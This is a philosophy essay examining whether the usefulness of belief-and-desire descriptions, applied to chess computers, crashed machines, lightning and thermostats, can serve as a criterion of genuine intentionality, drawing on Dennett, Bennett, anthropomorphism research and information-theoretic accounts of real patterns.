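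In 1971 Dennett called the decision to take the intentional stance "pragmatic" and said that it is not intrinsically right or wrong. A stubborn opponent can refuse to take it and "accept its checkmates". On this view, an opponent who stops talking about what the computer wants when the screen freezes has dropped a method that no longer works. The change doesn't show whether the computer had beliefs or desires before the crash. Dennett later connected the stance more closely to real patterns in behaviour, which makes the choice look less free.

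### What people say when machines misbehave

The gloss also suggests that people stop talking about a machine's beliefs and desires when it breaks down. Psychologists have tested a claim close to this one, and their results mostly support the opposite.

The main evidence comes from *Making sense by making sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010), a study of anthropomorphism, the habit of ascribing human characteristics, especially mental states, to things that are not human. *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* (Waytz, 2013) describes five of the team's studies of gadgets and robots. In one, the more often people said their computers malfunctioned, the more they regarded the computers as having minds.

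That is only a correlation, and people who already think of their laptop as a difficult character may be more likely to notice and remember its faults. But three of the other studies compared gadgets and robots that operated predictably with ones that didn't, and participants attributed more mental states to the unpredictable ones in all three. The unpredictable machines also produced more activity in brain regions people use to think about minds.

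In the remaining study, everyone watched videos of a robot, and the researchers paid a randomly chosen group to predict what it would do. The paid group then rated the robot as more humanlike. This is perhaps the most telling result, because both groups saw the same robot and only the need to predict it differed. The researchers think people ascribe minds partly because they want to understand and control what is around them, so things that are hard to understand or control seem more like they have minds. Nicholas Epley, who worked on these studies, gives the example of a car in the Chicago Booth article *Are you looking at me*. If the car starts, the driver thinks no more about it, but if it doesn't, "then you give it a mind" and get angry at it.

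Other experiments that Waytz describes fit this explanation. Barrett and Johnson showed people marbles moved by an electromagnet. People who controlled the magnet rarely described the marbles as having intentions, but those who did not control it did so significantly more often. Eyssel and colleagues told some participants that they would interact with an unpredictable robot. These participants anthropomorphised it more than people who expected a predictable robot or no interaction. In Morewedge's experiments, people played games for money against an unknown partner. They were more likely to think the partner was an intentional agent rather than a mindless computer when they lost or received an unfair share.

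Unpredictability is not the only reason people ascribe beliefs and desires to machines. The American Psychological Association's *Human-like robots may be perceived as having mental states* reports three experiments with 119 participants, which suggest that people may see a robot as acting on its own beliefs and desires, and not just its program, when it appears to engage with them and show humanlike emotions. A chess computer without a face or voice gives no such cues. But *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, a 2026 review of research on robots, points out that people also ascribe intentions and personalities to plain computers that nobody designed to seem human.

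People may also blame a machine when it fails, which they rarely do with a mere object. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* cites a study by Hinds and colleagues in which people blamed a humanlike robot more than a machinelike one for failing at a task. In a later study by Kim and Hinds, people gave more blame and more credit to a robot that behaved autonomously than to one that did not, even when its autonomous behaviour had not directly contributed to the task.

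### Accidents and the absence of a mind

A robot study that compares people and machines more directly helps clear up an ambiguity in the word "non-intentional". Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017), in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, gave students pictures and short descriptions of a character called Ellis in a kitchen. Ellis was a woman for 47 of the students and a humanoid robot for the other 43. Ellis did eight things, including mopping the floor, lying about having cooked the dinner, burning a cake and breaking a glass. The students rated how intentional, controllable and desirable each behaviour was, and how plausible they found seven kinds of explanation for it. They rated the robot and the woman very similarly, although their ratings differed systematically on how well goals and lasting traits explained the behaviour.

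Someone who says that Ellis did not break the glass intentionally means that it was an accident. Thellman and colleagues describe a model of everyday thinking in which people count a behaviour as intentional only if they see in it a desire for an outcome, a belief about how to achieve it, an intention, the skill to carry it out and awareness of doing so. An accident lacks at least one of these, but calling something an accident does not deny that whoever did it has beliefs and desires. Ellis can break a glass by accident while wanting to cook a good dinner.

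So a chess computer's blunder may be unintentional in this sense while its opponent still describes the machine as wanting to win. Whether any of a crashed computer's states are about anything is a different question. None of the eight scenes showed a robot that had stopped working altogether; even the one that burnt a cake had only done a job badly.

The experiments on unpredictability have a similar gap. As Waytz describes them, they compare reliable machines with erratic ones, rather than with machines that have stopped working. The malfunctions in the study of computer owners presumably include some complete crashes, but the study does not separate these from smaller faults. Chicago Booth mentions people who curse at a computer that crashes just before a big presentation, but this is a familiar example, not an experiment. There is fairly good evidence that people talk more about minds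 when a machine behaves erratically, but little evidence that they do so when it does nothing.

### Whether people mean it

People who say a machine has a mind may not believe it. Theriault and Young (2014) point out that people can take the intentional stance towards things that have no mind. The owner of an unreliable clock may say it has its own agenda while knowing that its behaviour has a physical cause. Thellman and colleagues make the same point with Donald Duck. To follow the film, viewers have to understand that he is angry with the chipmunks stealing his pancakes, but they do not think he exists.

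Epley takes the brain scans to suggest that seeing a mind in a gadget "may not be mere metaphor". The scans show that people's brains respond to an erratic gadget in some of the ways they respond to a person. But following a cartoon presumably also involves thinking about mental states, so we cannot tell from the scans whether the participants believed what they were saying about the gadgets. Many people may have no settled opinion. Levin (2011) suggests that adults may treat computers socially only because they have a vague understanding of how computers and people differ in their ability to represent things.

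Dennett thought that the less well a creature adapts its behaviour, the more we hedge when we ascribe beliefs to it. His example is a duckling that follows the first moving thing it sees after hatching. We say that it "believes" this thing is its mother, but we put the word in quotation marks. In the gadget studies, people ascribed more mental states to the machines that behaved erratically. This need not contradict Dennett, because people can talk about a thing's mind more often and mean it less. For example, a driver may call a stalled car stubborn several times in one morning without ever believing that it is.

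### Why the talk continues when it no longer helps

The two conditions under which Dennett expected the intentional stance to be useful explain much of this. There must be no practical way to predict the system from its program or physics, and its behavior must come from a good design for reaching some goal. A laptop that keeps freezing meets only the first condition, because whatever makes it freeze is not part of such a design. A good chess program meets both. Its opponent knows as little about its inner workings as the laptop's owner knows about the laptop's, but can predict its moves correctly by reasoning about the best move. In the position after 3.Qh5, the opponent can rule out 20 moves by assuming that the program wants to avoid mate, but assuming that the laptop hates its owner doesn't help the owner predict when it will freeze next.

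If the psychologists are right, people talk about a thing as having a mind mostly because they have no other way to predict it. *Seeing Minds in Others* similarly concludes that people fall back on intentional explanations of machines when they are very uncertain and have no better explanation. They do not first check that the machine is well designed, and they may not notice afterwards that the explanation did not help.

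One of the 2010 studies suggests why they may not notice. Participants watched short films of animated shapes, a puppy, an alarm clock on wheels and a humanoid robot. They wrote about two of these as if they were human and about the other two objectively. They then reported that they better understood the two they had humanised and felt more able to predict them. *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* concludes that the influence may run in both directions, with unpredictable things prompting talk of minds and this talk making them seem more predictable.

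But the study measured how well people felt they could predict these things, not how well they could. Waytz says it is unclear whether people who anthropomorphise a chess computer are any more likely to beat it. Dennett thought that ascribing beliefs and desires to the best programs of his day worked when no other method was manageable, but he was relying on the common experience of playing against them. An experiment would be easy enough to run. One group could predict a program's replies by asking what it wants and what it has noticed, while another used only records of its earlier games. Researchers could count each group's correct predictions, then ask both groups to predict when a faulty machine will freeze. Asking what the machine wants should help people predict moves but not freezes, though they might feel equally confident about both.

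If the criterion of intentionality is whether people actually describe a thing as having beliefs and desires, an unreliable laptop meets it better than a reliable one, and better still as its faults get worse. Yet nobody thinks that a laptop acquires beliefs by malfunctioning. If the criterion is whether such descriptions help people make correct predictions, the failing laptop does badly, while the chess computer does well as long as it plays sensibly. An argument based on how people's descriptions of a computer change when it crashes therefore has to be about which descriptions are useful, because people often keep talking about a machine's mind after such talk has stopped helping them.

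## The argument for the impasse, premise by premise

Two arguments support the claim that belief-and-desire language can't tell us which things have genuine intentionality. The first is about things that the language fits even though they have no minds. The second is about a single machine that the language fits during play but not after a crash. The arguments are easy to confuse because both can use the chess computer as an example, but they have different conclusions and weak points.

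### Two arguments and a dilemma

The argument from false positives goes as follows:

1. People can successfully use intentional descriptions to predict lightning, thermostats and chess computers.
2. At least one of these things has no genuine intentionality.
3. A criterion of genuine intentionality must exclude everything that lacks it.
4. Therefore, the success of an intentional description is not a criterion of genuine intentionality.

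Lightning belongs in this list too. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) recalls an electrician who explained how to protect an underground water pump from it. The electrician said that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground, but something may trick it into taking a worse one, so the owner should make a better path more obvious to it. This advice is useful, and someone who knows no physics can follow it.

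The argument from one machine is more ambitious:

1. An intentional description applies to the chess computer while it plays but not after it crashes. During play, it applies for the opponent but not for the repairman.
2. If the description reported a fact about the machine, it would apply at all times and for everyone.
3. Therefore, the description reflects people's purposes and not a fact about the machine.

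A description "applies" here if it helps someone predict what the machine will do next. If the argument from false positives is sound, the chess computer may still have beliefs, because the lightning might be the only false positive. If the argument from one machine is sound, an opponent who says that the computer wants to win is not reporting anything about it, even during a good game.

If we accept that belief-and-desire language fits some things that have no beliefs or desires, we reach an impasse in using it as a criterion of intentionality. We could count everything it fits as having intentionality, but then we would have to include lightning. Or we could count only the things that really have intentionality, but then we would need some other way to identify them, and once we had that, we would no longer need the language.

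Young, in *On Dennett's Conditions of Personhood*, reached a similar dilemma. He distinguished really being a person from being one only in the sense that others treat you as one, much as being chic is entirely a matter of what other people think. He then argued that if taking the intentional stance towards something is enough to make it an intentional system, anything can be one. Suppose a television breaks down, and its owner fixes it with the vibrations he makes by angrily saying "You'd better shape up or else". He can then explain the repair by saying that the television meant to upset him, realised he was angry and was sorry. This explanation also predicts that threats will work. Young thought we could do the same with any law of nature. For example, we could say that two bodies in space love each other and please each other by adjusting their attraction to their masses and the distance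 between them.

The alternative is to count only things that really have beliefs and desires. Young feared that this would exclude everything, including people, because science may one day explain all human behaviour mechanically. The impasse concerns a different worry, that we would not know which things to count. Young saw this problem too. He wrote that to justify describing his car as an intentional system, "I need to know that the object really is an Intentional system."

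The dilemma leaves out the option of counting as genuine cases only the things that the language fits *well enough*. Young's bodies in space would not qualify, because nobody can work out how strongly they attract each other from the claim that they are in love. We have to know the law of gravitation first and then make up feelings to match. Dennett rejected a similar example in 1981, a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This description predicts only that the lectern will stay put, which we already knew. Perhaps no standard of this kind would admit all and only the genuine cases, but the dilemma does not show that.

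It is also an exaggeration to say that belief-and-desire language contributes nothing if we need another test as well. Provided that it fits every genuine case and fails to fit many other things, it could narrow the search, just as a metal detector saves people on a beach a lot of digging even though it responds to bottle caps as well as coins.

Dennett thought that separating the systems that really have beliefs from those we merely treat as having them would be "a Sisyphean labor", unless someone ended it by fiat. He proposed instead that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively by taking the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense. In effect, he set a higher standard for how well belief-and-desire language must fit a system's behaviour and denied that having beliefs involves anything more.

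### Explaining the stance without mentioning belief

Slors (2015), in *Two Improvements to the Intentional Stance Theory*, raises a related objection, that Dennett's account is circular. Dennett holds that we can discern beliefs only by taking the intentional stance. If so, Slors argues, we understand the word "belief" only because we can take that stance. But taking the stance is usually defined as predicting a thing by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, which uses the words the stance was supposed to help us understand. Slors compares the stance to a lens. Someone who asks what the lens consists of learns nothing from hearing that it lets us see beliefs. Defining the stance as a way of predicting behaviour does not help either, because physics is also a way of predicting behaviour.

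A more familiar circle runs between beliefs and desires. In Dennett's example of a man under a tree, the man's position is evidence of what he believes only given what he wants. If we ask him whether he thinks the tree will shelter him, his "yes" is evidence only if he wants to tell the truth, and so on without end. Dennett replied that we can break this circle in the long run because people mostly have the beliefs and desires they ought to have in their circumstances. This reply concerns how we find out what a particular man believes, so it does not answer Slors, who is asking what it means to ascribe any belief at all.

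Slors's own solution is to describe what people do when they take the intentional stance. He draws on a proposal by Daniel Hutto and Glenda Satne, who regard ascribing beliefs as a practice that people learn from each other. The description would cover when people use words like "belief" and "desire", what they infer from them and what social rules they follow. Slors admits that it may be extremely hard to produce. He also thinks that Dennett can't use this solution, because Dennett says that animals take the stance, and that people can take it towards things, such as thermostats, that play no part in human practices.

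A small part of the description is easy to give for chess. After 3.Qh5, an opponent can list Black's legal moves, cross out those that allow mate or lose the queen, and expect one of the rest. These instructions can leave out belief only because the rules of chess supply the goal and both players can see the whole board. To predict what a person in a kitchen will do, we first have to work out what she wants and what she has noticed, which is much harder to describe without using the words we are trying to explain.

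Even if Slors is right, the circle does not by itself make the language useless as a test. An opponent can check whether the intentional stance predicts the computer's moves without first deciding whether the computer has beliefs. Breaking the circle would not make the test accurate either. A complete account of how people use "wants" would include the electrician's use of it for lightning, and we would still have to ask whether the electrician was saying something true. The circle does rule out defending the test by saying that the stance works because it detects beliefs and that beliefs are whatever the stance detects, since this explains neither why the stance works nor what beliefs are.

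### Knowing that lightning wants nothing

The argument from false positives depends on our already knowing that some describable system lacks intentionality. We may be able to know this before we have a criterion for deciding such cases, because people can often be sure of a particular case without a general test. Someone who watches a forger print a banknote knows that the note is fake, even if they can't tell fakes from real notes in a shop. If a detector passes that note, this one mistake is enough to show that the detector is faulty.

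Nearly everyone is more confident that lightning wants nothing than they are of any theory that implies otherwise. Young relied on this sort of confidence. He sometimes railed at his shoes for hiding from him in the morning, but he knew he was being childish. People are not always so careful in their judgments about minds. *Interrogating artificial agency* (Wong, 2025) mentions a classic demonstration that people attribute agency even to flat geometric figures that appear to move. But this tendency makes people see too many minds, so it gives us no reason to distrust them when they deny that lightning has one.

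Wong also argues that if we discovered that nothing inside a system could plausibly support its agency, we would stop calling it an agent, however well it had passed our behavioural tests. If people would react that way, they do not treat the success of a description as decisive. An interpretivist could reply that this reaction would be a mistake, and a prediction about what people would say does not settle who is right.

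The argument depends on the choice of example more than it appears to. We can safely say that lightning lacks intentionality, but describing it in terms of beliefs and desires is of little use beyond helping to protect a pump. That kind of description is far more useful for a chess computer, but people dispute whether the computer lacks intentionality. So the argument easily defeats a lenient criterion, on which any successful intentional prediction is enough. A defender can respond by requiring more success, and the critic then has to find a system that meets the higher standard and still clearly has no beliefs.

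### Freezing water and changing observers

The argument from one machine depends on the premise that if the description reported a fact about the machine, it would apply at all times and for everyone. The part about time is false. The water in an ice tray may be liquid in the evening and solid the next morning, but it really was liquid earlier. In the same way, the computer might have had beliefs and desires during play and lost them when it crashed.

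The crash even counts against the conclusion that the description reflects only our purposes. When the machine freezes, its opponent still wants to win and to know its next move, but the machine has changed. If the intentional stance worked before the crash and doesn't work after it, its success must have depended at least partly on what the machine was doing.

The comparison with water does not help with the opponent and the repairman, because they are dealing with the same machine at the same moment. Here the argument confuses what is useful to someone with what is true. While a dentist drills a woman's tooth and thinks about enamel and nerves, her husband may be in the waiting room wondering whether she is frightened. The dentist has no use for the description "frightened", but if she is frightened, this is as true for the dentist as for her husband. Similarly, a repairman who doesn't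 ask what the computer wants has not discovered that it wants nothing.

Change over time is therefore separate from dependence on an observer. Water can freeze and thaw, but whether it is frozen at a given moment does not depend on who is looking. Whether a church is to the left of the town hall does depend on where the viewer stands, though from any one spot their arrangement may look the same for centuries. An argument that starts from a crash is about change over time, so it can't establish that intentionality depends on an observer.

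In 1971 Dennett made being an intentional system relative to an observer's way of predicting. By 1981 he thought it intolerable to say the same about belief, since a creature might then be a believer from one person's point of view but not from a cleverer person's. He admitted that he had sometimes invited this reading. His revised view was that people are free to take the intentional stance or not, but that whether it would succeed is a perfectly objective matter. The Specter of Reason blog post *The Intentional Stance* (2014) objects that Dennett cannot both treat our stance as what makes something an intentional system and appeal to objective constraints. But the two claims in the revised view are compatible, just as a nurse can choose whether to take a patient's temperature but not what the reading will be. The objection has more force against the 1971 definition, which leaves open whose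 predictions have to succeed.

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1993) asks why we should ever explain an animal's behaviour by its thoughts and wants when a chemical explanation would be deeper and more precise. We might do so because we don't know the chemistry, but that reason depends on us and may no longer hold once we learn more. A better reason, which doesn't depend on us, is that an animal may seek food in many different ways and in response to many different cues. The explanation that it wants food and does what it thinks will provide it covers all these episodes, whereas no single chemical explanation covers just this range of behaviour.

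Bennett contrasts this with an animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One simple rule covers everything it does, so we have no reason to mention thoughts or wants. He thinks the same is true of thermostats. He also advises Dennett to stop using the word "stance", because it makes Dennett sound as if he thinks we can ascribe beliefs wherever we like. If Bennett is right, an opponent and a repairman who disagreed about whether the intentional description was justified could settle the matter by studying the machine's behavior, whatever each of them wanted from it.

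This does not save usefulness as a criterion. If the test is whether the description helps the person using it, the computer passes when the opponent applies the test and fails when the repairman does. The result of a test for a fact about the machine shouldn't depend on who applies it.

### Asleep at the board

The intentional stance also predicts human behaviour badly at times. Suppose a woman playing Black falls asleep after 3.Qh5. Her opponent expects g6, Qe7 or Qf6, but she makes no move. A passer-by who knows nothing about chess but can see that she is asleep makes the better prediction. Nobody concludes that she has stopped wanting to win or believing that White's queen is on h5, let alone that she never had that desire or belief.

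Aristotle, in *On the Soul*, distinguished having knowledge from exercising it and compared sleep to "knowledge possessed but not employed". Philosophers now draw a similar distinction between standing and occurrent beliefs. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Eve believes that birds are cute. Her belief is occurrent when it is at the front of her mind, perhaps because she is watching a sparrow take a dust bath, and standing the rest of the time.

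Theories of belief differ on how beliefs persist during sleep. If beliefs are representations, they can stay in memory. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, stores this fact and recalls it when needed. If beliefs are dispositions, as Schwitzgebel argues in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2000), a believer is disposed to act, think and feel in certain ways, other things being equal, which they are not during sleep. According to the blog Conscious Entities (2016), Crane also treats beliefs as dispositions and considers it a merit of his view that they persist when we are unconscious. He distinguishes thinking, a temporary act, from belief, a continuous state.

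General anaesthesia is a harder case for the dispositional view. A tap on the shoulder would wake the sleeping player, and she would then defend f7, so in a fairly ordinary sense she is still disposed to do so. A patient under anaesthesia does not respond to taps or questions. We could say that the drug only masks her dispositions, as packing material masks the brittleness of a glass. A well-packed glass won't break when dropped, but it is still just as brittle, because the glass itself has not changed. Something similar is probably true of the patient. But then our reason for saying that she keeps her beliefs is that something in her lasts through the operation, even though nothing she does then reveals it.

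A computer that loses power with the game saved resembles the sleeping player in that it still stores the position and can resume the game when the power returns. So if the computer believed during play that White was threatening mate, it may keep that belief while it is off, and the crash would then not even show that it had lost its beliefs.

The comparison does not show that the computer ever had beliefs. We were already sure that the woman had beliefs when she was awake, and her falling asleep gives us no reason to change our minds, but we had no such assurance about the computer. Nobody thinks that a written record of the game has beliefs, even though it also preserves the position overnight.

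Searle (1990), in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*, argues that unconscious intentional states must be accessible, at least in principle, to consciousness. This condition would separate the woman from the computer. The sleeping player meets it because she can wake up and think about the game, and the patient meets it if she can regain consciousness. A computer that is never conscious does not meet it, whether it is winning, frozen or unplugged. On Searle's view, such a computer has no beliefs even before it crashes.

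### Having a capacity and using it

Wong distinguishes whether a system can act at all from whether a particular stretch of its behaviour is an action, and this distinction also applies here. A person's leg may kick by reflex, or a hand may rise because a magnetic pulse stimulates the brain. Neither movement is an action, but the person is still an agent. Likewise, a frozen computer is not choosing a move, but it may still be a machine that can choose moves.

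The word "capacity" covers several conditions, however. A newborn child can learn chess one day, a sleeping player already knows how to play, and a player at the board is using what she knows. Someone could install a chess program on a blank computer, an unplugged chess computer already has one, and a computer in the middle of a game is running it. Damage is harder to classify. If a chip burns out, the program may still be on the disk, but the machine can't run it until someone replaces the chip. We could say that the machine has lost the capacity or that it has a capacity it can't use for now. If someone has erased the program, the capacity is definitely gone. An opponent sees no move whether the machine is unplugged, has a burnt-out chip or has had its program erased, and can't tell which from the failed prediction alone.

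### When a person stops making sense

Severe mental illness raises a different problem, because a person may be awake and active but do nothing that others expect. One of the psychiatric patients Dennett mentioned obsessively does the opposite of what people suggest. An attendant can manage him by relying on this pattern. The attendant no longer assumes that the man will do what is reasonable, but still relies on him to understand what people say, because a man who stands up whenever someone tells him to sit must understand the word "sit".

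Rashed (2018), in *More Things in Heaven and Earth*, discusses the philosopher Derek Bolton's warning that observers may abandon intentional explanations too quickly. One observer may see a child's tantrum as an attempt to get another toy, while a second thinks the child is just tired. People who can't make sense of a patient may likewise conclude too hastily that some physical mechanism has failed. Failing to find a reason for the behaviour does not show that the patient had none.

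In the Dakhla oasis in Egypt, where Rashed did research, people explain some puzzling behaviour by saying that a *jinni*, a kind of spirit, has possessed the person. A farmer who was sleeping badly and feeling low went to a healer, who concluded that a *jinni* called Girgis was harassing him in revenge because he had unknowingly damaged Girgis's home. The healer reasoned with Girgis and assured him that the farmer had meant no harm. On Rashed's account, the healer explains the trouble by the spirit's beliefs and desires instead of the farmer's, whereas people elsewhere might look for a fault in the farmer's brain. These observers disagree about how to explain the farmer's condition, but whether he has beliefs does not depend on which of them is observing him.

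When a person seems to believe two contradictory things, Dennett thinks there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs they have. A stricter realist would say that there is a fact but that the intentional stance cannot reveal it. Even if Dennett is right, the person can have definite beliefs about many other things, such as where they live. Failed predictions may therefore leave us unsure what someone believes without giving us any reason to think they believe nothing.

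### What a successful prediction is worth

Usefulness fails as a criterion even though the crash alone does not prove that the computer had no beliefs while it was playing. Intentional descriptions are useful for predicting lightning, they help the computer's opponent but not its repairman, and they fail to predict the behavior of a woman asleep at the board. A defender could count the sleeping woman as having beliefs by requiring only that the descriptions work at least sometimes, as Dennett's definition does, but that also makes the test easier for lightning to pass.

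The success of a description could still be evidence of intentionality, but its strength depends on how likely the description would be to succeed if the system had no beliefs. Suppose, with invented figures, that the intentional stance has a 95% chance of working well on a chess computer with beliefs and a 90% chance on one without them. Its success then multiplies the odds that the computer has beliefs by 95/90, or about 1.06, which hardly changes them. Watching more games would not help much, because they would only confirm what we already knew, that the stance works well.

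The two chances should be close for a chess computer, because its programmers tried to make it choose good moves. If they succeeded, an opponent who expects good moves will usually be right, whether or not the machine believes anything. Dennett similarly argued in 1971 that an intentional prediction does not depend on any particular picture of how a system works inside, so its success can't confirm one. People who think a belief is a particular kind of internal state will therefore want more evidence than successful predictions.

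A power cut is even weaker evidence. A computer without power makes no moves whether or not it had beliefs during the game, so its failure to move doesn't change the probability that it had them.

People with different theories of belief would also use different probabilities in the calculation. For an interpretivist, being predictable enough from the intentional stance *is* having beliefs, so the probability that a system is that predictable without having beliefs is zero. On Searle's view that probability could be high, since a machine might play excellent chess without being conscious. An interpretivist and a follower of Searle could correctly predict every move of the same game and still disagree about whether the computer believed anything.

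## Stricter tests of when belief-and-desire language earns its place

People can use belief-and-desire language to predict lightning, so its usefulness alone cannot be a criterion of intentionality. A defender can raise the standard by counting an intentional description only if it lets people predict things that no simpler description would. Lightning would fail this test, because the electrician could have said that lightning tends to follow the path that conducts best, which is no longer than saying what lightning wants and leads to the same advice. The test might offer a way out of the dilemma, because people could apply it without already knowing which things really have beliefs. Whether it works depends on what "simpler" means and on which things still pass.

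### The thermostat and the Martians

Dennett's lectern clearly fails, since we can predict that it will stay where it is without ascribing a desire to it. A thermostat is harder to classify. Anyone who knows that it turns on the boiler below a set temperature can predict as much as someone who says it believes the room is too cold, but Dennett was willing to grant it about half a dozen beliefs. He doubted that they were about heat, since the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it differently.

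Dennett then imagined giving the thermostat an eye to spot people shivering, an ear to hear them say they are cold, and enough knowledge of geography to work out that a room in Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also buys its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do and makes it harder to replace talk of its beliefs with one short rule. Dennett thought there was no "magic moment" at which such a device starts to represent the world. If he is right, a strict test can rank the improved thermostat above the ordinary one, but any line between them will be partly a matter of choice.

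Robert Nozick objected to tests that depend on what we find practical. Suppose Martians were so good at physics that they could predict everything we do from the movements of particles, including Wall Street's closing prices days in advance. They would not need the intentional stance to predict us, just as an engineer does not need it to predict a thermostat. From their point of view, we would seem to have no beliefs.

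Dennett replied that these Martians would miss a real pattern unless they also saw us as having beliefs and desires. Suppose they correctly predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. Countless other movements, by him or someone else, would also have counted as ordering those shares and had the same effect on the market. The Martians could calculate the effect of each variation from physics, but they could not say what the variations have in common.

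In another part of the story, a Martian and an Earthling compete to predict what will happen after Mrs Gardner answers her telephone. She asks the caller about coming home early and bringing the boss to dinner, and says to pick up some wine on the way. The Earthling predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only by tracing the car's whole journey, including how it slows at an intersection and avoids a collision. The Earthling can make the prediction without knowing about the intersection.

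Dennett admitted that the contest is flawed because a Martian who competes against an Earthling already treats the Earthling as having beliefs. He concluded that any beings who observe, predict and communicate must at least see themselves as having beliefs. The stockbroker matters more for the strict test, because a simpler description has to cover every case that the intentional description covers. If it had to cover only one event, everything would fail the test, since someone could in principle predict each event from physics alone.

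### Bennett's unity condition

Bennett made this requirement explicit and called it the unity condition. Talk of thoughts and wants has to group episodes that we could not otherwise group. His example is an animal that seeks food in many ways. To find out whether an animal is seeking food, we collect the situations in which it behaves in the relevant way. If they all share a certain smell or visible shape, we can explain the behaviour as a reaction to that. But perhaps the best single description of the situations is that the animal could do something that would bring it food, and the best single description of its movements is that they tend to do so. In that case we cannot describe the pattern without mentioning food-getting, and we may say that the animal wants food.

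As it stands, this would work only for an animal that never made mistakes, but a real one may snap at bark that looks like a fly. Bennett therefore also allowed situations that are similar, given the animal's senses, to ones where it could get food. The animal's movements only have to be of a kind that would probably have brought it food in the situations these resemble.

The unity condition also helps to establish *what* an animal wants. A monkey that calls when a leopard is near may want its companions to climb a tree, or to believe that there is a leopard. Suppose its calls do not always make them climb, but do tend to make them act in some way that suits the presence of a leopard. Bennett would take this as evidence that the monkey wants to affect what they believe.

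A chess computer seems to meet Bennett's condition. After 3.Qh5 it may block the white queen with a pawn or defend f7 with its own queen. In other games it may meet a threat of mate by capturing a bishop or moving its king. The positions share no arrangement of pieces and the replies share no type of move, but each time the computer met a threat of mate. Bennett said that his condition concerns only the complexity of the behaviour, not the difference between animals and artefacts.

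The program is a single mechanical explanation of all these moves, but it also explains the computer's blunders and its choice of opening, and a program with quite different instructions could avoid mate too. An animal's nervous system likewise explains everything the animal does. Bennett's condition can therefore require only that no mechanical explanation covers exactly the cases that the intentional one groups together, not that there be no mechanical explanation at all.

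### Patterns as short descriptions

Bennett said that his condition can be met to different degrees, but he offered no way to measure them. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) took a measure from the mathematics of randomness.

Dennett considered pictures made of 900 dots, each black or white, in ten rows of ninety. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits, a bit being the answer to one yes-or-no question. If every row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, a short sentence can describe the picture instead. If nine dots have the wrong colour, listing the exceptions adds only about 90 bits, because about ten bits are enough to identify one dot out of 900. But if half the dots, chosen at random, have the wrong colour, the sentence no longer saves anything. Dennett defines a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can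 concoct it".

He then applied this idea to the Game of Life, the mathematician John Conway's grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on comes on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell goes off. Applying this rule predicts every step perfectly. A large enough arrangement of cells can carry out any computation, including a chess program. An observer could predict the program's next move by updating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. It is far easier to work out the best move on the board and predict that, but the prediction will be wrong if the program plays badly or stray cells drift in and break the arrangement.

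In this example the intentional stance mainly saves calculation. The rule of Life is very short, and together with the starting arrangement it is enough to predict everything that follows. But Dennett's definition of a pattern depends only on the length of a description, not on the work of using it. Anyone proposing a strict test has to specify whether "simpler" means a shorter description or less calculation, because a short description may be far too slow to use.

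We can also choose between a simple description with many exceptions and a complicated one with few. Dennett imagined Jones and Brown betting on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts that he will often be wrong, while Brown has found further order in what Jones treats as noise, and both can get rich. Similarly, two people might ascribe somewhat different beliefs to an acquaintance, predict her equally well over the years and still disagree about whether she will order the steak or the lobster. Dennett thought there might then be no fact about which beliefs are really hers. So even when a strict test shows that some intentional description is worth having, it may not show which one.

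### A game in bits

We can measure predictions of chess moves in the same way. The penalty for an event is −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the predictor gave it beforehand. The penalty is one bit for a probability of one half and two bits for a probability of one quarter.

Suppose a computer plays 20 moves in a game and has 30 legal options each time. Someone who guesses blindly gives every option a probability of 1/30, so the surprisal is about 4.9 bits per move, or about 98 bits for the game. An opponent who takes the intentional stance and always gives the actual move a probability of one half has a total surprisal of only 20 bits. The 78-bit difference measures how much better the opponent predicts by reasoning about what the computer wants and has noticed.

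One half may be too generous. In 1981 Dennett estimated that perhaps half a dozen moves in a typical position have anything to be said for them. Ten years later he wrote that the intentional stance can usually eliminate only ninety percent of the legal moves, which would leave three out of 30. An opponent who treats six moves as equally likely needs about 52 bits to specify the computer's moves over the game, and one who narrows them to three needs about 32. Both figures assume that the computer never plays a move outside the opponent's list.

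A careful opponent allows for surprises. If she divides 95% of the probability among the three best moves and 5% among the other 27, an expected move takes about 1.7 bits to encode and a surprise about 9.1. She does worse than blind guessing on the surprises, but better over the whole game as long as there are no more than eight of them. So the strict test doesn't require the computer to play perfectly.

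Now suppose the computer crashes and someone checks the frozen screen 20 times. "Nothing will happen" has a probability of practically 1 each time, so recording the 20 observations takes practically zero bits. Saying that the computer wants to keep still would work equally well, but it would save nothing, because no description can use fewer than zero bits. The same is true of the lectern. Over a day that includes several games and a freeze, the intentional description still saves 78 bits a game.

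These figures leave out the bits needed to state the method of prediction. "It wants to win" is short, but someone who didn't know chess would also need the rules and some idea of what makes a move good. The 78 bits saved in one game are only enough for about ten letters of ordinary computer text. A thousand games would save 78,000 bits, or nearly ten kilobytes, which is enough for a simple chess program.

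The computer's own program is an alternative description, since anyone who has it can predict every move without further information, unless it contains a random element. Suppose the program takes ten million more bits to write out than the opponent's method, but the opponent's method needs one extra bit for each move. The program then becomes the shorter description after ten million moves. The intentional description could therefore be shorter over a thousand games but longer over a million, although the computer had not changed.

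The result also depends on what the predictor knows at the start. Suñé and Martínez (2019) base their criterion for real patterns on conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs one set of data when given another. No general procedure can find the shortest program, so we can sometimes show that an intentional description has a simpler rival, but we usually can't prove that it has none.

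### Agents and devices

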